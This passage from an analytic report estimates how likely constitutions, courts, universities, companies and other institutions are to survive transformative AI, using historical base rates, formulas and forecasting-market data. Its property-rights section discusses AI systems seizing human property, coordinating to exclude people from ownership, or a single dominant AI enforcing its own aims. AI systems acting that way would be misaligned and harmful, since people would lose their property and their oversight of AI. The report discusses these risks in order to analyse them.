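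Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about AI's capabilities have been harder to defend. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported. In a separate comparison, described in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction has not clearly failed, since the professionals as a team still tied with the AI systems, but it could fail soon. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that events have already disproved some of Narayanan and Kapoor's statements about how much engineering it takes to turn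 a language model into a useful product.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with rapid progress in AI capabilities, because it is about what happens after capabilities improve. They acknowledge that they might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that their framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improving AI might cause. This exception matters more than it did in 2025, because AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies.

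Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about organizations, slow adoption inside an institution doesn't guarantee it time to adapt, because the pressure often comes from outsiders, who can change their habits much faster. Students began using AI for their coursework before most universities had changed their exams, and programmers abandoned Stack Overflow in under four years. Slow adoption protects a tax office more than a newspaper, because it helps most when an institution's competitors and users are also slow, or when its users have no legal alternative.

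### Small differences between countries

The three arguments so far treat institutions as broadly alike. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to be a "critical juncture", Acemoglu and Robinson's term for a large shock that turns small differences between institutions into big ones, as the Black Death did for serfdom.

They give several reasons for this. AI affects many industries in different ways, and it changes faster than the law, so a country's existing laws shape its response. In a 2024 study they cite, American social media platforms removed fake images that people reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations, because copyright law was much stronger. Access is also very unequal. The United States and China have more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputing power, while 2.2 billion people are not online. Governments also disagree about what AI is, so some are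 preparing for extreme risks and others for lost jobs.

A larger shock can magnify the effect of the same difference in institutions. Suppose two countries start equally rich, but one has institutions that let it grow twice as fast. If they grow by 2% and 1% a year, the faster-growing one is about 10% richer after ten years. If AI raises those rates to 20% and 10%, it is about 2.4 times as rich. Nagar and Eaves conclude that countries will diverge most if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated in a few places. If it advances slowly and spreads widely, governments will have time to copy what works elsewhere.

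Copying is the main reason to doubt that small differences must grow. Countries have often imitated each other's constitutions and universities, and DiMaggio and Powell found pressure to become alike even among organizations that gained nothing from it. A poor country might also adopt a foreign AI system more easily than it could train thousands of judges or doctors.

Critical junctures are also much easier to identify afterward. Historians know that the power of Eastern European lords to cap wages was decisive, but few people in 1340 could have picked it out from hundreds of other differences between East and West. The idea is therefore a good reason to expect varied outcomes and to distrust any single forecast for "courts" or "parliaments" worldwide, but it is little help in predicting which countries will do well.

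### Who would enforce property rights

Property rights are a useful test of these arguments because they depend on enforcement. A deed or share certificate is worth something only if courts, police or other owners will act on it. If people could no longer earn wages, many would depend on what they owned, and therefore on whether those with power still had a reason to respect ownership.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. It argues that people and AI systems would then gain more from trading with each other than from fighting, as is often true of countries. The argument is strongest while people still have something to sell.

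In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi (2026) argues that AI systems with property would have a reason to respect human property even if human labor were worthless. If a group of AI systems seized everything people owned, each system would have to wonder whether it would be next. Owners would stop investing, and the whole economy would suffer. He gives the example of Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other American states could easily win a war against Alaska, but if they took its wealth, nobody's property would seem safe afterward.

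This can be put as a simple condition. Let h be the share of all wealth that belongs to the people whose property might be seized, and let d be the share of all wealth that the seizure would destroy by frightening other owners. Suppose everyone else acts together. They own 1 − h before the seizure and 1 − d afterward, so they gain only if

h > d

If people own 20% of all wealth and the seizure would destroy 30%, the others end up with 70% of the original total instead of 80%, and they lose. If it would destroy only 5%, they end up with 95%. (This ignores the cost of fighting and any moral objection.)

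The disagreement is mainly about the size of d. While people work, d is large, because workers who have lost everything stop producing. Once AI does all the work, d comes only from fear among other owners, and it may be small if the victims are a clearly separate group. For example, Bavaria's rulers took the abbeys' property in 1803 without destroying ordinary people's confidence that their own property was safe. In AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi also discusses partial seizures, which might frighten other owners less.

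Assadi says his argument would fail if a single AI system became more powerful than everyone else combined, if AI systems learned to coordinate almost perfectly, or if they agreed that only AI systems can own property. He thinks a slow transition would make all three less likely, because people and many different AI systems would work in the same companies under the same laws. He puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI capability, driven by AI improving its own software, at 5% to 10%. This is a personal judgment based on what he calls extremely noisy data, and his argument is much weaker for anyone who thinks the chance is higher.

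The answer therefore depends on who does the enforcing:

| Enforcer | Reason to protect people's property | When that reason fails |
|---|---|---|
| An elected government | Voters own homes and savings | The government no longer needs voters' support |
| A few people who control the most capable AI | They need other owners to invest and trade | Their AI can make everything they want |
| Many separate AI systems with property of their own | Each could be the next victim | They can agree to exclude only people |
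| A single dominant AI system | Its aims include respecting ownership | Its aims don't include it |

Human enforcers may be as great a danger as AI systems. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, a skeptical essay about property after superintelligence, points out that a person who controlled a superintelligence might need to buy off a few powerful people, but far fewer than all property owners. Kulveit and colleagues' argument raises the same problem for governments, because a government that didn't need its citizens' work or taxes would lose less by taking their savings. Independent courts and fair elections, if they survived, would make this harder.

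Lock-in could instead protect existing owners indefinitely. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes one version in which AI does all the work, so nobody can get rich by working or starting a company, and everyone has equally good AI investment advice. Everyone's wealth then grows at the same rate, and today's inequality becomes permanent. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that AI that replaces labor will entrench the already powerful and weaken society's incentives to care about people.

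But equal returns are far from certain. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that industrialists quickly overtook Britain's landowners in wealth by investing in factories, which earned much higher returns than land. If a family's savings grow by 5% a year while the economy's total wealth grows by 20%, after twenty years the family will be more than two and a half times as rich, but its share of all wealth will have fallen to about 7% of what it was. This happens even though no one takes anything from the family and the courts still recognize its ownership.

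## Forecasts for particular institutions

The two tables below give rough estimates, based on the historical record, of how likely particular institutions are to survive transformative AI. Each estimate starts with how often similar institutions have ended, then allows for faster change and for the institution's own features. The percentages are original to this report, not published findings.

### One constitution on two clocks

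National constitutions are a good starting point because researchers have dated nearly all of them. Half last more than 19 years, the figure also given in the University of Texas at Austin's *Government Professor Launches Google Constitutions Website at U.N. General Assembly* (2013). If the risk is the same every year, the chance that a constitution lasts n more years is

0.5^(n/19)

For ten years this gives 69%.

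That calculation assumes ten ordinary years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If current trends continued until AI systems were doing as much research as people, AI research effort would then be growing at least 25-fold a year.

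To illustrate rapid AI-driven change, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form within eight months.

If a constitution's risk depends on how much the world changes rather than how many years pass, such a decade is as dangerous as an ordinary century. The chance of surviving it would then be 0.5^(100/19), or under 3%. The forecast therefore depends far more on whether we measure risk by calendar time or by amount of change than on any detail of the base rate.

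The Lindy estimate is much more optimistic. It gives a 230-year-old constitution, slightly younger than the American one, a 96% chance (230/240) of surviving ten ordinary years and a 70% chance (230/330) of surviving a century of change.

The two methods give such different results because the base rate treats the constitution as typical. A constitution with a 19-year median lifespan would have only about one chance in 4,400 of reaching age 230, so one that old has almost certainly faced a lower risk. Ord notes that one more person's survival hardly changes what we know about human mortality, because life tables already cover millions of people. Constitutions differ much more than people do, so a constitution's long life is better evidence that it is sturdy.

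But the 70% figure is inconsistent, since it measures the past in years and the future in amount of change. If change was half as fast in the constitution's first 130 years as in its last 100, the constitution has lasted through about 165 years' worth of change at the recent pace. That lowers the estimate to 165/265, or 62%.

### Whether faster change means more endings

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up much more than human thought or the schedules of political institutions, and they don't claim that institutions would end ten times as fast. They also imagine the past century with the same technological change but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Decisions would get worse under those conditions. On the compressed timescale, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that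 a decision made in 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

Slow political and legal schedules could also protect institutions. Politicians tend to close an agency after its opponents win power, and most democracies hold only two or three national elections a decade, however fast technology moves. Treaties have notice periods for withdrawal, and legislatures need time to write a law abolishing an institution.

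Constitutions provide some evidence that risk rises with the pace of change. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions lasted 21 years on average up to the First World War and 12 years since, which implies that the yearly risk of a constitution ending rose by about 75%. The shorter lifespans remained after they adjusted for wars, coups, wealth and the age of the state. World income per person, a crude measure of technological change, grew roughly twice as fast after 1950 as in the century before 1914. But empires also broke up in the later period, and many countries wrote their first constitutions, so technology may have had little to do with the shorter lifespans.

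In other records, institutions ended less often in later periods. American businesses that opened after 1994 closed at a lower rate than those that opened in the late 1940s. International organizations ended most often in the 1940s, and only 8% of them ended in the 2000s, when internet use was spreading around the world. Conquest has ended far fewer states since 1945 than before, although technology has changed faster.

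A compromise is to assume that only part of an institution's ordinary risk grows with the pace of change. Let c be the pace compared with normal, and s the share of the risk that grows with it. Ten calendar years then carry as much risk as

10 × (1 − s + s × c)

ordinary years. With a century of change in a decade, c is 10. If s is 10%, the decade is as risky as 19 ordinary years, and the typical constitution has a 50% chance of surviving it. If s is 50%, the decade is as risky as 55 years, and the chance is 13%.

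Little evidence supports any particular value of s. Technology was a clear cause in about three of the 21 deaths of major international organizations that Dijkstra and Debre listed, which suggests about 14%. The estimate from constitutions would be 75% if faster change caused the whole increase in their risk, but it probably did not. A range of 10% to 50% seems reasonable, though it is an extrapolation, because nobody has seen the pace of change rise tenfold.

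### Adjusting for an institution's features

Ease of amendment has the largest measured effect. The fifty-year survival chances that Elkins and colleagues estimated, 70% for easily amended constitutions and 13% for ones that are hard to amend, imply that each standard deviation of ease multiplies the yearly risk by about 0.42. A court that can review laws against the constitution multiplies it by 0.57. A 19-year median means a yearly risk of about 3.6%, so a constitution with both advantages has a risk of

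3.6% × 0.42 × 0.57 ≈ 0.9%

This gives a 91% chance of surviving ten ordinary years and a 40% chance of surviving a hundred. Accounting for two known features therefore closes much of the gap between the 3% base rate and the 70% Lindy estimate.

The result is somewhat too favorable, because many constitutions in the original group already had such courts. The method also fits the US Constitution badly. Because the US Constitution is very hard to amend, the method would give it a yearly risk of nearly 5%, and at that rate it would almost certainly have ended long ago. Its survival must depend on things the two adjustments leave out, such as the country's wealth and judges' willingness to reinterpret the text.

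Legal protection roughly halves an institution's risk of being abolished, judging by American agencies that Congress created by statute. But a statute can keep an agency in existence without keeping it operating, as USAID shows.

There is conflicting evidence on whether independent funding helps an institution survive. Savings help it through a bad year, but they can also make it a target. Bavaria's rulers closed the abbeys partly to take their wealth. Having several functions probably helps, since an institution that loses one can continue with the others, but the measured benefit among international organizations was small and uncertain. Neither feature justifies a precise adjustment to a forecast.

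There is no historical base rate for how an institution's dependence on human labor affects its survival, because no earlier technology could do most of the work of an office, a court or a classroom. This dependence should affect whether an institution keeps its function much more than whether it keeps its name. For example, a legislature can leave a court open after AI systems have taken over most of the court's research and drafting.

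### Chances of surviving in name

The first table applies the formula to ten kinds of institution over ten years. "Slow" means ten years' worth of change at the recent pace, "fast" means thirty, and "very fast" means a hundred. Each range runs from s = 50% to s = 10%.

| Institution | Ordinary yearly risk | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally recognized state | 0.2% | 98% | 96–98% | 90–96% |
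| Typical national constitution | 3.6% | 69% | 48–65% | 13–50% |
| Constitution with easy amendment and judicial review | 0.9% | 91% | 83–90% | 61–84% |
| National court system or body of private law | 0.3% | 97% | 94–96% | 85–94% |
| Established government agency | 1.5% | 86% | 74–83% | 44–75% |
| International organization | 1% | 90% | 82–89% | 58–83% |
| Established university | 0.5% | 95% | 90–94% | 76–91% |
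| Local newspaper | 2.3% | 79% | 63–76% | 28–64% |
| Listed company, as an independent business | 6.7% | 50% | 25–44% | 2–27% |
| National church or long-established abbey | 0.2% | 98% | 96–98% | 90–96% |

Some of these yearly risks are much better supported than others. The rates for typical constitutions, international organizations and listed companies come directly from large datasets. The newspaper rate is the net loss of American titles since 2004, so it already includes the damage the internet did. It is slightly lower than the true closure rate because new papers offset some of the closures.

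By a rough count, about ten states have disappeared since 1945, over about 11,000 state-years, or 0.1% a year. The table uses twice that rate because powerful countries may stop defending the norm against conquest. The rate for agencies is between Kaufman's estimate for old agencies and Lewis's for new ones.

The university rate comes from medieval Europe, where about 32 of the 50 universities founded by 1400 were still active that year. Assuming they had existed for a century on average, they closed at a little under 0.5% a year. The rate for religious bodies comes from the Benedictine abbeys, which lasted nearly 500 years on average. That rate would be far too low for a small congregation that rents its hall.

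There is no such count for courts and private law, so their rate is a guess. It is set slightly above the rate for states because a revolution can abolish the courts while the state survives, as in Russia after 1917.

The family is not in the table because it is a set of rules and roles, with no founding dates or closures to count. It has outlasted every recorded upheaval, including revolutions that took families' land and businesses. Its chance of surviving another decade in some recognizable form must be well above 99% at any of the three speeds.

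The ranges account only for uncertainty about s, so the true uncertainty is wider. They also leave out closures that happen together, as when Bavaria closed nearly all of its abbeys in 1802 and 1803. If very fast change brought a one-in-ten chance of a government abolishing a whole class of institution, every figure for that class should fall by about a tenth.

### Chances of still doing the work

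Nobody has dated the loss of function for most institutions, so the formula can't be used to predict that loss. The nearest thing to a base rate is Gray's finding that only about half of international economic organizations were alive and functioning.

The figures in the second table are therefore judgments, rounded to the nearest five percentage points. Each is the estimated chance that an institution will still be doing its current work, with comparable authority, in ten years.

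| Institution | Work that has to continue | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Enforcing laws and collecting taxes across its territory | 95% | 90–95% | 70–90% |
| Constitution with easy amendment and judicial review | Limiting leaders and letting voters remove them | 80% | 60–80% | 25–65% |
| Courts and private law | Settling disputes in time, with judgments people obey | 90% | 70–85% | 35–75% |
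| Government agency | Carrying out its main legal duties | 75% | 55–75% | 20–55% |
| International organization | Making progress toward its mandate | 75% | 50–70% | 20–50% |
| University | Teaching, and awarding degrees that show what graduates can do | 85% | 45–75% | 15–50% |
| Local newspaper | Original reporting on its area | 60% | 35–55% | 10–40% |
| Listed company | The same line of business, under any owner | 80% | 55–75% | 15–50% |
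| Religious body | Leading worship and keeping members committed | 95% | 85–95% | 65–90% |
| Family | Raising children and caring for relatives | 95% | 90–95% | 70–90% |

States are likely to persist because AI could make it easier to collect taxes and watch for crime. But a government might become better at controlling its territory while becoming less responsive to its citizens. That danger makes constitutions less likely to persist, since they are meant to keep leaders answerable.

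Constitutions can also be too slow to amend. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of January 2049 for the next amendment to the US Constitution. They put the chance that Congress would call a convention to propose amendments before 2028 at 6%, in nextbigfuture's *Will Congress call an Article V convention before 2028?* (2022). If a century's worth of change arrived in the 2030s, American judges and legislators would probably have to deal with all of it under the existing text.

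Courts and universities work too slowly to keep up with very fast change. If technology changed ten times as fast as it does now, a two-year lawsuit would span twenty years' worth of change at today's pace. A four-year degree would span forty years' worth, so much of the first year's material could be out of date by graduation. The estimate for universities is lower because AI can already produce the coursework that many degrees rely on, whereas a court's judgment still binds people even if AI helped to write it.

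Agencies and international organizations could use AI to do more with fewer staff, but they need politicians to keep giving them authority. An international organization usually needs dozens of governments to agree before it can take on a new task, so it is likely to fall further behind than a national agency. Technical bodies that set standards everyone needs should do better than the table suggests.

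Unlike other institutions, companies are less likely to last than the work they do. About a quarter of listed companies merge or change hands in a decade, and their business often continues under the new owner. Very fast change threatens the business itself, because customers may stop wanting the product.

Worship and family care depend less on being the cheapest or quickest way to get something done. Many people would not accept a machine in place of their priest or mother, even if it gave better advice. This is a guess about what people will keep wanting, and it could be wrong for those who grow up with AI companions.

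Forecasting questions often combine whether an institution's name survives with whether it keeps performing its function. *Will Columbia University be a going concern on January 20th, 2029?* counts the university as having failed if it closes or merges, but also if it loses half its students or fires many tenured professors. Columbia could therefore count as having failed while still operating under its own name.

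### Open forecasting questions

Public forecasts of whether institutions will continue to exist are mostly close to the rates in the first table. On Metaculus' *When will the European Union cease to exist?* (2023), which only 17 people had answered, the median answer was 2104, with a 25% chance that the EU would end before mid-2062. If the risk is constant, that 25% chance implies a risk of about 0.8% a year, slightly below the 1% for a typical international organization.

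In Metaculus' *How many nations will there be in the United Nations by 2050?* (2020), 35 forecasters gave a median of 197, compared with 193 members now, and a 2% chance of fewer than 185. The total could hide some disappearances if new states replaced them, but it leaves little room for a mass extinction of countries. A separate group of 145 forecasters gave a 6% chance that a single government would rule 80% of the world's population and economy by 2100, in Metaculus' *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?*

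In Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024), 99 forecasters gave a 5% chance of reaching 2050 with neither a major global conflict nor artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. So Metaculus users apparently expect the system of states to outlast at least one very large shock, although different people answered each question at different times.

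Prediction markets that use play money are less reliable. In December 2025, traders in *Will the U.S. presidency still exist until each of these years' elections?* gave the office a 93% chance of existing at the 2028 election, 83% in 2032, 73% in 2036, 69% in 2052 and 73% in 2056. The last two prices are inconsistent, since the question requires the office to exist continuously and the chance of that can't rise over time. The prices imply that nearly all the danger falls in the next decade or so, which could reflect a belief that AI will soon bring a crisis. It could equally mean that few people want to tie up play money for thirty years.

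Another such market, *Will the United States of America hold a Constitutional Convention by 2050?*, stood at 44% in July 2025. The states have never forced a convention under Article V, the constitution's amendment clause, which took effect in 1789. From that record, Laplace's formula gives a chance of about 10%.

Traders in *Which states have veto power in the UN Security Council in 2050?* gave each of the five current holders a 92% to 97% chance of keeping the veto. One commenter pointed out that the UN Charter has no procedure for taking a veto away, and that any holder can block an amendment. The forecast is therefore mainly about a legal right, which could survive even if governments stopped listening to the Security Council.

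### Political scientists on American democracy

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) comes closer to forecasting function. In July 2026 the group, which monitors American democracy, asked 568 political scientists what kind of political system the United States would have in 2032. On average they gave these probabilities:

| System in 2032 | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on leaders | 24% |
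| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 41% |
| Unfair elections, weak checks | 27% |
| Leaders whom voters can't remove, no real checks | 8% |

The Constitution could remain in force in all four cases. The first two, in which it would still serve much of its purpose, have a combined probability of 65%. However, 41% of the political scientists thought that the country already had unfair elections and weak checks.

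Such experts have been too pessimistic in the past. Little, in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, checked 69 bad outcomes that earlier Bright Line Watch surveys asked about. The experts gave them an average probability of about 45%, but 22% happened. If the same correction applied to the two worst systems, their combined probability would fall from 35% to about 17%. But Little tested forecasts of specific events, such as deadly election violence, and judgments about a whole political system may have a different bias. Little also found that bad events the experts rated as very likely usually happened.

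The political scientists' forecasts for 2032 depended heavily on who wins the 2028 presidential election. In July 2026, they rated American democracy at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. They expected a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat won and 49 if a Trump-endorsed Republican won. One election could therefore affect how well the Constitution functions as much as several years of technological change.

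Bright Line Watch also chose the questions for Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, which averages forecasts of events that would damage democracy. By July 2026, 11 of the 37 events it was tracking for 2025 and 2026 had happened. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* praises the index for making every question public, but warns that people who picked the questions in 2025 would naturally have thought of that year's dangers, which could make earlier years look safer than they were.

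### The Elon University survey

*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports on a survey of experts on AI and society that Elon University conducted between December 2025 and February 2026. The survey did not cover whether institutions would survive. It found that 82% of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. Just over half (53%) expected most people to be somewhat or very resilient in adjusting, and 45% expected little or no resilience.

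The respondents were not a random sample. Elon invited more than 4,000 people, including AI executives, researchers and critics, and encouraged them to share the link. Only 386 people answered any part of the survey, and 62% of those who gave a location were in North America. People with strong views about AI were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages can't be generalized to all experts.

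The written answers contain more about institutions, and the respondents disagreed. Sam Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected powerful AI to destabilize institutions within two to four years and wrote that "many existing systems will break". The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer expected people to cope as they had with earlier challenges. Greg Sherwin predicted that birth rates would keep falling as digital contact replaced relationships, which would weaken the family without abolishing it.

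Hammond's prediction is hard to compare with the tables because a system can break in several ways. If he means that many courts and agencies will do their work badly by 2030, his prediction is compatible with the second table under very fast change. If he means that they will close, the historical rates make it unlikely, even if half of their ordinary risk grows tenfold.
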